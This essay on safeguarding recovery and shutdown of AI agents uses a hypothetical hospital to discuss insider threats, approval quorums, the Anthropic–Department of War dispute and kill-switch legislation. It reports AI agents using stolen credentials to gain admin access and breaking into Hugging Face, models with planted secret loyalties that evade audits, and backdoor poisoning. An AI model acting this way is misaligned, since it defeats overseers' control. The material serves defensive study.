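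Barrett and colleagues recommend a "breakglass" procedure, an emergency bypass for when the approval system breaks. They would restrict it to a small team working from specially secured rooms, monitor every use and test it regularly. The bypass is also a backdoor around the approvers, so if the hospital builds one, it should only allow stopping the servers.

### Approvers from outside the company

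A single event could affect all five colleagues in one office, because they have similar laptops, the same managers and the same fire alarm. Adding people from elsewhere, such as the AI developer, another hospital group or a law firm, makes this less likely.

Simply including two outsiders among the five doesn't ensure that either takes part, because the three employees can still act alone. The hospital could instead require two of its three employees and one of the two outsiders. With the earlier percentages, the chance of failing to act rises from 0.86% to 3.8%. In return, if the 1% deception fools only the employees, the chance of wrongful use is:

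$$(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00725) \times (1 - 0.95^2) \approx 0.17\%$$

This is less than a sixth of the 1.1% for five employees who can all fall for the same trick. The gain disappears if the outsiders approve orders through the hospital's own web page.

Outsiders also have their own interests. A developer in a dispute over unpaid bills might withhold its approval, which is a reason to have two outside bodies and require approval from only one. Barrett and colleagues observe that auditors pose a similar problem, because a coworker understands the work but may be too close to the person doing it, while an outside private auditor may want to be hired again.

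An outsider who doesn't know what a normal recovery order looks like may approve anything that arrives with an urgent message. The hospital can test for this by including a false order in some drills, such as one that names the wrong release, and recording how many approvers reject it.

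## Insiders who could misuse or block recovery

A dishonest approver could reject the false order in a drill and still take a bribe to sign a real one. Approval rules limit that danger by requiring several people to agree, but insiders at the hospital group have different powers. An engineer may hold part of the recovery key, while the chief executive holds none but can dismiss everyone who does.

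### The engineer with the recovery key

An engineer who holds the whole recovery key can take over 1,000 servers alone. Splitting the key among five people and requiring three of them to use it protects against this, because a dishonest engineer would have to recruit or deceive two colleagues. Requiring physical presence doesn't stop an engineer who has a badge to enter the site, and a log may only identify the culprit afterwards.

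Vetting is also weaker than managers tend to assume. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies as lessons for nuclear sites. It reports that many insiders showed no sign of dishonesty until long after they were hired. In one study it cites, of sabotage against computer systems in critical infrastructure, 92% of cases followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the insiders. The study looked only at people who committed sabotage, so it can't show how many equally worrying employees did nothing. Still, the hospital can easily cancel an engineer's share of the key before telling them they have lost their job.

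Insiders also work together. In one database of crimes at guarded sites, about 10% involved several insiders, yet no nuclear security expert in a survey rated such a conspiracy as highly credible. The hospital should therefore avoid choosing three approvers from the same small team.

### The administrator who can change the approval rules

An administrator who holds no share of the key may still control the list of approvers. They could replace three of the five names with accounts of their own and then approve any order. Making the list longer wouldn't stop them. The list is safer if it is stored in the servers' protected firmware and changing it requires the same extra approvals and waiting period as changing the recovery keys.

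At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt that Elon Musk's company xAI uses for its chatbot Grok on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the new text instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI admitted that the change had circumvented its code review process for prompts.

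xAI investigated and reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can read and comment on them, and promised further checks on employees' ability to change them. Neowin notes that the company did not say who was responsible. It was also not the first such incident, because xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for biased answers in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

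Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only if the published text matches the one in use. Someone who can edit the live prompt without review could leave the public copy unchanged. A server that loads only prompts signed by two reviewers would be a stronger safeguard, because it would reject a prompt that an employee changed without review. The hospital could require the same signatures for its ordering agents' prompts.

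### The coerced employee

In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, although its vault opened only when two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan describe how the thieves went to the managers' homes dressed as police, kidnapped their families and forced the two men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

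The two-person rule failed because one gang could find and threaten both people. Vetting wouldn't solve this either, since an honest employee will usually protect their family. The trial also illustrates how hard it can be to tell a victim from an accomplice, even years later, so a recovery mechanism shouldn't depend on telling them apart.

Spreading approvers across several cities and adding a delay works better, because a gang then has to reach people in each city and hold them hostage through the delay, when colleagues may notice they are missing.

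### The AI agent with staff credentials

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI agents can betray an organisation's trust much as employees do. It had few real cases to cite, but a clear one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to become administrators of internal systems.

RUSI distinguishes between checking human insiders before an organisation trusts them and monitoring them afterwards, and it expects both to apply to AI. Neither is enough to protect recovery, because tests before deployment may miss the situation in which an agent misbehaves, and an agent with an approver's password could send an order before anyone reads the monitor's alert. The hospital should give agents no role in approving recovery. It should also require approvers to press a button on a hardware token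 that displays the order on its own screen, because an agent that has taken over an approver's computer can't press the button.

Using several agents as approvers would add little protection. Five copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a malicious instruction that fools one will probably fool the rest. Human approvers could create the same problem if they all relied on one AI assistant to summarise recovery orders. If the assistant described a change of keys as a routine restoration, it would mislead them all, just as the altered web page misled Bybit's signers.

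### The chief executive

A chief executive can tell the approvers to sign, and replace anyone who refuses. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. Adding more employees as approvers won't help if they all work for the same executive. Approvers whom the executive can't dismiss offer better protection, provided the servers accept a replacement approver only after existing approvers, including one from outside the company, have signed the change.

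*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes this concern much further and argues that AI developers' security must hold against even their most senior insiders. A coup has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed a single leader, nobody would be left to refuse. The people best placed to arrange this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The argument concerns a possible future in which AI is far more capable than it was in 2025, but it applies directly to recovery, because a mechanism that can reinstall the software on an army's drones can also change whom the drones obey.

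Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of military AI. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of strategy would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Either arrangement would slow some orders, which a military may be reluctant to accept in a war.

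Armies should also buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI projects, so that one compromised supplier can't control the whole force. Each autonomous weapon should have a remote off-switch that people control, and the switch should be hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Control of the switch should also be divided, because a switch that only the head of state controls would be useless against a coup they led.

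Forethought recommends that different teams within an AI company control different stages of a model's development, even when AI could do all the work. Several people should review all the code used in development. Immediately after training, the company should take a fingerprint of the weights, such as a hash, store it in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match. An executive who secretly replaced the model would then have to alter every stored copy. A team of testers should also try to defeat these measures in combination, under realistic conditions.

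Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still considers them worthwhile, partly because some are hard for one person to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The US government's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. The government couldn't change the contract on its own, but it could designate the company a supply chain risk.

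Another reason is that many leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the coups that leaders never attempted. Forethought also expects safeguards to last longer if they take little time, since a leader then has less excuse to remove them.

### When the known-good state is already corrupt

Suppose that in March an insider at the AI developer trains the hospital's model to have a secret loyalty, a tendency to advance one person's or group's interests while appearing to work normally. In April the developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and signs it as part of a known-good state. In September an intruder seizes the hospital's servers. The engineers remove the intruder by wiping the servers and reinstalling the signed version. Every hash matches and every server passes remote attestation, but the reinstalled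 model still has the secret loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne describe three broad ways to compromise a model:

- An outsider can plant harmful material in public data that a developer later uses for training, without knowing whether it will survive the developer's filters.
- Someone with inside access can corrupt the mostly private data that developers use in later training.
- An attacker can replace the finished weights with a different set.

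A stored fingerprint can reveal a replacement made after the fingerprint was recorded, but not corrupted training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even in the largest model tested. Banerjee and Aarne believe that current models cannot scheme persistently on someone's behalf, but that models may soon be able to.

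The hospital could require an independent auditor to sign each new version before anyone records it as known-good. How far the hospital can rely on that signature depends on what the auditor can inspect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted secret loyalties in small open models. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalties unless they were told whom the models served. Checks of the training data did better.

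Forethought would therefore give auditors access to the model's weights, its training data, the training code and the record of changes to that code. For companies that refuse to give outsiders this much, Forethought suggests that an internal team use the full access while outside auditors work with less. This compromise offers little protection against a chief executive, who employs the internal team. Banerjee and Aarne say that examining the weights can often reveal backdoors that questioning the model misses, but that it is expensive for the largest models and attackers can design around it. Even an audit with full access therefore makes a corrupt baseline less likely but can't rule it out.

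If investigators discover the insider, the hospital can return to a version from before that person had access, but it may not have one. If the developer keeps only its last four quarterly releases, and the insider had worked there for 18 months before anyone became suspicious, all four are suspect. Keeping one version from each year would help, and at 500 gigabytes per version, ten years of weights would take up only 5 terabytes.

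An older version may also have inherited a secret loyalty from an earlier model. Developers use existing models to write code and produce training data for new ones, and Forethought describes how a secretly loyal model could make its successors loyal too. Restoring a version from before one insider arrived removes only that insider's changes. The hospital should also return the older model to service in stages, because it may have different weaknesses from the current one.

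A model from another developer could serve as a second baseline. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers, partly so that one model can be used to check another's output. The hospital could keep a second developer's model tested and ready for drug ordering. A dishonest employee at one company would probably have no access to the other company's model, though the two models might still share a flaw if both developers trained on the same corrupted public data.

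### Insiders who refuse or delay recovery

An insider can also do harm by withholding approval. Suppose the intruder entered through an old account that the hospital's head of IT had forgotten to close. The head of IT is one of the five approvers, and recovery will lead to an investigation that could expose his mistake. He asks for more evidence, then for a meeting, while the hijacked agents keep ordering drugs. Another approver might refuse because of a pay dispute or a bribe from the intruder.

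Requiring more approvals makes this problem worse. If an order needs *k* approvals from *n* people, *k* dishonest approvers can misuse recovery and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. The two numbers always have the same total:

$$k + (n - k + 1) = n + 1$$

If the hospital has five approvers and raises the number required from three to four, misusing recovery takes four people instead of three, but blocking it takes only two instead of three. The hospital can make both harder only by adding approvers. With seven approvers and four required, either one takes four people.

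Requiring an outsider's approval has a similar drawback. If an order needs approval from two of three employees and one of two outsiders, any two employees can block it, and so can the two outsiders together.

The mechanism handles a refusal the same way whether it is sabotage or good judgement. Vasily Arkhipov showed good judgement when he blocked an order by refusing to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo. The hospital should therefore protect the right to refuse, but ask for a written reason that the other approvers can read. If an approver hasn't answered within 30 minutes, the request should go to a named substitute. The substitute must be as hard to compromise as the original approver and shouldn't work for them.

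A reluctant approver can do less harm if any other approver is allowed to suspend the agents' orders alone and each site already holds a signed restoration order. Neither measure helps if an insider has already switched recovery off.

### Separating the roles in a recovery

Separation of duties can apply to recovery. One person requests it, others approve the request, technicians carry it out, and an auditor checks their work. Three hypothetical insider cases show how well this works for the hospital.

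**A technician tries to install their own software.** Site 7 needs restoring, and the approvers have signed an order for release 42. The technician loads an altered copy, but the server rejects it because the signature doesn't match. The technician then opens the case and tampers with the electronics. The auditor's verifier, which runs elsewhere, may detect that the server's measurements are wrong and withhold the server's new credentials. This separation of roles works as long as the technician doesn't also maintain the verifier, but tampering with the security chip itself might still succeed.

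**The developer's chief executive plants a loyal model.** The executive has a small team train the model and presents it to the hospital as an urgent security update. The request looks normal, so the approvers sign it, the technicians install it correctly, and the auditor confirms that the servers run the approved version. Separating the four roles fails to stop the executive, even though everyone does their job, because they all rely on the developer's word that the update is good. Stopping this requires someone independent to examine the model before it is approved.

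**The head of IT prevents a recovery.** If only the head of IT can trigger recovery, they can block it by never sending the approvers a request. Separating the roles makes this problem worse, because anyone who holds a role alone can veto recovery. The hospital can avoid this by having enough people in each role that no one person can block it.

| Role | Who holds it | What happens if one holder refuses |
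|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the 20 site managers | Another manager makes the request |
| Approve | Any three of five approvers | Three of the other four can approve |
| Execute | Two technicians at each site | The other technician does the work |
| Audit | An outside firm with its own copy of the logs | Restoration goes ahead, but nobody can add a new version |

In this design, restoring an existing version can't wait for a reluctant auditor, so the auditor checks it while it happens or afterwards. Adding a new version or changing the approvers can usually wait a few days, so those changes need the auditor's signature. This gives the hospital a chance to stop the dishonest chief executive without letting the auditor block an emergency recovery. An urgent security fix is an exception because it is a new version that can't easily wait, and the hospital might have to suspend the agents'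 ordering powers until the auditor had examined it.

The auditing firm's staff know exactly how the hospital protects itself, which makes them dangerous insiders. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. They recommend especially close review of the people who know most about an organisation's defences. The hospital could have a second firm repeat a sample of the audits each year, without telling the first firm which ones.

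## Who may switch recovery off

Approval rules and audits protect a recovery mechanism only while it is on, and the hospital group has good reasons to want the ability to disable it, temporarily or permanently. The group may fall out with the AI developer. The developer may go bankrupt and its keys pass to a buyer the hospital group doesn't know, or a researcher may find a flaw that lets strangers trigger recovery.

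If the hospital's administrator can disable recovery, an intruder with the administrator's account will disable it before doing anything else, and the engineers may not find out until they try to retake the servers. The servers can't tell the intruder from the administrator, because both use the same password. But if nobody at the hospital can disable recovery, the developer keeps its backdoor into 1,000 servers for as long as the hospital uses them.

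### Intruders disable recovery first

MITRE, a US research organisation, includes "Inhibit System Recovery" in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods. Windows can keep earlier copies of a computer's files, and attackers delete them with Windows' own administrative tools. They can also turn off the automatic repair that runs when a computer fails to start. In a cloud account, they can delete stored copies of servers and cancel the policy that makes new ones. WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted many English hospitals in May 2017, deleted the earlier copies of files on the computers it infected.

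Administrators use these tools to delete old copies and free disk space, so the tools work for anyone with an administrator's rights and don't require a flaw in Windows.

The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,974 IT and security staff whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. In *The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (2024), it reports that 94% said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and that 57% of those attempts succeeded. About 54% of the victims therefore lost control of at least some backups. The median cost of recovery was $3 million for organisations with compromised backups and $375,000 for the others.

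Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and its survey relies on victims' own accounts. The difference in cost also overstates the effect of losing backups, because an attacker who reaches them has probably done more damage elsewhere. But the hospital still has strong reason, based on the survey, to expect that an intruder will look for its recovery mechanism.

### The Department of War and Claude

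A customer can also fear a power that its supplier holds and that the customer cannot switch off. That fear was central to the US government's 2026 case against Anthropic, whose two restrictions on military use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026) quotes a March court filing in which the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

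Part of the department's evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, wrote that this raised doubts about "whether they would cause their software to stop working", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Nobody disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

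Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" once the government has deployed a model on a secure network. Anthropic engineers with security clearance could work on a deployed model only with the department's permission and supervision. The company had also offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations.

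The government soon changed its argument. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contrasts two declarations by Michael. On 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. On 24 March he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

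### Power over the next version

Updating Claude is a bigger change than patching ordinary software, because Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic can respond to what they find but does not run or supervise the tests.

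The department can therefore refuse any update, but if it refuses them all, its model falls further behind every few months. Judge Gregory Katsas raised this problem at the appeals court's hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He told Anthropic's lawyer that it made little difference whether the court looked at the current model or the one the department would need in three months, which would be "totally different from the AI of today".

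How well testing protects the department depends on what Anthropic might do. Testers would probably notice if a model refused a common military task. They might miss a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances, since Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only question a model overlooked narrow secret loyalties. The fear that Anthropic could sabotage Claude through an update is therefore technically reasonable, but the same fear applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the district court noted that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update.

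The remaining question was whether Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to commit sabotage. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of publicly losing the contract over them. This is a good argument against secret sabotage, but a weaker one against the possibility that Anthropic would openly train its next model to refuse certain work, which would also leave the department without a tool it had planned to use.

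### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026, the district court set aside one of the government's two designations of Anthropic. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

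On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this designation rests on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation whatever the motive. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

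The majority did not need to find a kill switch. It answered Anthropic's denial by observing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users. The district court had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

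Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. Her objection matters to anyone who builds safety restrictions into a model, because almost any restriction changes how the product works.

The ruling was still in force in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

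After the developer gave up the live switch, the customer still distrusted it. To be independent of its developer, a customer also needs another source for the next version, and changing suppliers takes time. The department gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What the missing switch costs

If an intruder took over Claude on one of the department's classified networks, the department and its contractors would have to stop the model and cancel the stolen accounts without Anthropic's help.

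They could cut the power and reinstall the approved model from their own copy. But the copy would keep any weakness in the model that the intruder had exploited, and a replacement would first have to be trained and tested. Until the replacement arrived, the department could only restrict the model's connections or stop using it. Anthropic, by contrast, cut off Fable 5 for everyone on its own service in under five hours.

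A customer that can recover its systems alone loses little by refusing the developer's help. In the invented figures used earlier, recovery averts an average of $1 million of harm a year at the hospital group. If the group refuses the developer's help but its own engineers can avert 80% of that harm, the refusal costs it $200,000 a year. If nobody at the group knows how to rebuild the system, the refusal costs it the full $1 million.

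The arrangement for Anthropic's cleared engineers suggests a compromise: the developer can help only when the customer grants it access. The hospital could keep the developer's access off and have its recovery approvers switch it on for a few hours after a break-in. The ordinary administrators shouldn't control this switch, because an intruder using their accounts could then keep the developer out.

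### Apple's machines without a login

Some developers give up control because their users wouldn't trust them otherwise. *Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, 2024) describes the service that runs AI models when a task is too large for an iPhone. Apple designed the servers so that its staff have no privileged access to a running machine, even during a serious outage. Administrators cannot log in remotely, and staff can see only the logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance.

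Someone who stole an Apple engineer's password could not use it to read what people had asked the model. The drawback is that an engineer facing an unforeseen fault can't log in to investigate it.

Apple can still recover a machine by restarting it and installing new signed software. Restarting works well because the servers are meant to keep nothing from a user's request after answering it, and each restart discards the keys to anything left on the disk. The hospital's servers are harder to recover this way because their stock records have to survive.

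Apple also keeps the power to sign new versions, the power that worried the Department of War. It limits this power by publishing a fingerprint of every version in a log that anyone can inspect and nobody can alter undetected. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running a version in the log. Apple could still publish a bad version, but doing so would leave evidence for researchers to find. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, including the root of trust that produces the proof.

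### Keys that nobody holds

Smart contracts, programs like the one that controlled Bybit's wallet on Ethereum, let developers give up control more completely. Many have an owner, an account with special powers such as pausing the program or changing its fees. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes widely used code for smart contracts, provides a function called "renounceOwnership", which replaces the owner's address with one made up entirely of zeros. Nobody has a key for that address, so every function reserved for the owner stops working permanently.

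Renouncing ownership of a smart contract protects users from a dishonest owner and from anyone who steals the owner's key. It also prevents an honest owner from fixing a bug. If only the owner can restart a paused contract, and the owner renounces it during a pause, it stays paused forever. Users should also check what the owner has really given up, because some contracts let a separate administrator replace the whole program.

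Openly releasing a model's weights is just as permanent as renouncing a contract, but everyone who downloads the model can repair their own copy. Users of a renounced contract all share one program that none of them can change.

All these ways of giving up control are more convincing when outsiders can verify them. A hospital could check in a minute that a smart contract's owner had renounced it, but it would have to take a developer's word that no engineer had kept a key to the servers.

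### Oslo's buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo, tested what the makers of its electric buses could do to them remotely. It examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL underground, away from outside signals. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but found no evidence that the company had misused this access. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

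Ruter could cut the connection by removing the bus's SIM card. The manufacturer could then no longer stop the bus, but it also couldn't send remote updates, including security fixes. A mechanic would have to install each update at the depot.

Ruter also looked at ways to delay signals to the bus so that it could inspect updates before they arrived. As with the Department of War's testing of each new Claude model, the inspector may not recognise a harmful change. But the delay still prevents the manufacturer from stopping every bus at once without warning, provided Ruter controls the point where the signals are held. The hospital could pass its developer's updates through a similar checkpoint and try each one at a single site before releasing it to the other 19.

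### Compound's seven-day wait

A compulsory delay lets people object before a change takes effect, but it also holds up urgent repairs. People lend and borrow cryptocurrency through Compound, a program on Ethereum. In 2021, holders of its token, COMP, voted on changes to the program. A proposal went through two days of review and three days of voting, then waited two more days before taking effect. Users who disliked a change had time to withdraw their money.

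At the end of September 2021, an approved update to Compound introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody could turn off the distribution and that any repair would need the same seven-day process. About 280,000 tokens, then worth roughly $90 million, were at risk. The bug was public, and the people who stood to gain from it had a week to act.

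On 3 October, during the wait, somebody used a public function that moved about 200,000 more tokens from a reserve into the faulty program, putting them at risk. Some recipients returned what they had claimed, but Compound couldn't force them to.

In an emergency, a group called the pause guardian could suspend new borrowing and several other activities on Compound without a vote, but it could not suspend the distribution of tokens. The power to pause the distribution too could have limited the loss while leaving the seven-day rule in place for permanent changes.

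### Choosing a rule for disabling

The hospital could adopt any of the rules in this table, or combine them.

| Rule for disabling recovery | What an intruder with the administrator accounts can do | What the hospital must do to end the developer's access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | Disable recovery in seconds | Change one setting | Nobody has a chance to object |
| After a delay, with notice | Disable it only if nobody reacts in time | Wait | Abuse of recovery can continue during the delay |
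| By quorum | Nothing without capturing or deceiving several approvers | Persuade enough approvers | A few missing or hostile approvers can block the change |
| Only on site | Nothing without entering a building | Send someone to each site | Whoever controls the building can disable recovery |
| Irreversibly | Destroy recovery for good, if they can trigger the change | Trigger the change once | Nobody can restore recovery after a later break-in |

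Under the quorum rule, the hospital must be able to outvote the developer. Otherwise, the developer could refuse to let its own key be disabled and keep its power over the hospital. The on-site rule lets the hospital disable the key without the developer's consent, but only if the hospital controls the server rooms. An irreversible change, such as blowing a fuse inside a chip, should also require a quorum or an on-site visit, since a mistake would be permanent.

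The right length for a delay depends on how quickly people react to the notice. Suppose an intruder asks the servers to disable recovery, and the servers alert the approvers. Let *τ* be the average time before someone cancels the request, and assume that the chance of a reaction is the same in every hour. The chance that nobody reacts during a delay of length *d* is then *e*<sup>−*d*/*τ*</sup>. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly chance of such an attempt, *L* the harm if it succeeds, *p*<sub>2</sub> the yearly chance that somebody abuses recovery and the hospital needs to turn it off, and *c* the harm per hour until it does, the expected harm per year is:

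$$E(d) = p_1 L\, e^{-d/\tau} + p_2\, c\, d$$

The next table uses invented figures, with *p*<sub>1</sub> at 2%, *L* at $40 million, *p*<sub>2</sub> at 1%, *c* at $100,000 and *τ* at 12 hours.

| Delay | Expected yearly harm from intruders who disable recovery | Expected yearly harm from abuse during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| 1 day | $108,000 | $24,000 | $132,000 |
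| 2 days | $15,000 | $48,000 | $63,000 |
| 3 days | $2,000 | $72,000 | $74,000 |
| 7 days | Less than $1 | $168,000 | $168,000 |

With these figures, a delay of about two days is best, and a week is worse than a single day. But people react more slowly at some times than at others, and an intruder would probably make the request on the Friday evening before a public holiday, so three or four days may be safer than two. The delay only helps if people hear about the request, so the alerts must reach them by a route the intruder doesn't control, such as the approvers' own phones.

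If two approvers could impose an emergency freeze on recovery within an hour of discovering abuse, the expected harm from abuse would fall to about $1,000 a year, so the hospital could accept a week's delay before anyone disabled recovery permanently. An intruder who captured two approvers could use the freeze to block a genuine recovery. The freeze should therefore lapse after a day unless a larger group renews it, and three approvers should be able to lift it at once.

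The hospital can often keep recovery enabled. If it is in a dispute with the developer, it only needs to remove the developer's recovery key and keep its own. The servers could block the removal of any key until another has passed a test recovery on a spare machine, so that neither an intruder nor a careless administrator could leave the hospital without a working key.

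## Who the law lets order a shutdown or recovery

The hospital group can remove the developer's recovery key only if no law requires the developer to keep control. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several bills on emergency shutdown of AI systems. Lawmakers have to decide whether developers must keep a means of stopping their systems, who may order them to use it, and whether a customer may opt out. A law can settle one of these questions without the others. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export law to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5, although no federal law required AI developers to keep an off switch.

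### Which developers must keep an off switch

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. The bill would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

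The secretary of homeland security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law and revise them every year. The secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, but wouldn't have to include any of them in the final rules.

The bill does not require companies to protect the shutdown switch. A company could let one employee shut down a model alone, and would not have to check that a government order was genuine. The secretary could require such safeguards in the rules, which would be worthwhile because a forged order could shut off a model that thousands of organisations use.

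California's legislature passed a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers of any model that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a way to promptly shut down the model, its training and any modified versions they controlled. They would also have had to write down when they would order a shutdown, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the thresholds in the federal bill.

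The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they do rather than what they cost. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. The hospital's scheduling agents would probably count as high-risk if they assigned work based on employees' behaviour or personal traits. Ordering drugs for a pharmacy is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

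Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate an autonomous weapon's functions. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. These requirements may change. President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the week of the deadline.

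### Who may order a shutdown

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Others require no harm, such as when a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down, hides an action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

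Read literally, this last trigger would cover the hospital's hijacked agents, because the intruder's goals are not the hospital's or the developer's. It might also cover an agent that misread its instructions and stockpiled one drug. The secretary would therefore have a lot of discretion, although any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

The bill might still not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke in. The government could argue that the exclusion ends when agents leave the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The research model that did most of the break-in was also unreleased, so it may not have earned the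 revenue the bill requires. The draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the incident the trigger for the bill.

The secretary would act through the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency in the same department, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. But the secretary could order a shutdown without their agreement or a judge's prior approval.

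The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to decide. If the secretary didn't answer, the request would fail. A company that used its full 48 hours might wait a week to learn that it had lost, and the model would be off the whole time because the request doesn't suspend the order. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from the system would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

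The order has no expiry date. If it lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it, the government would have to justify keeping the model shut down.

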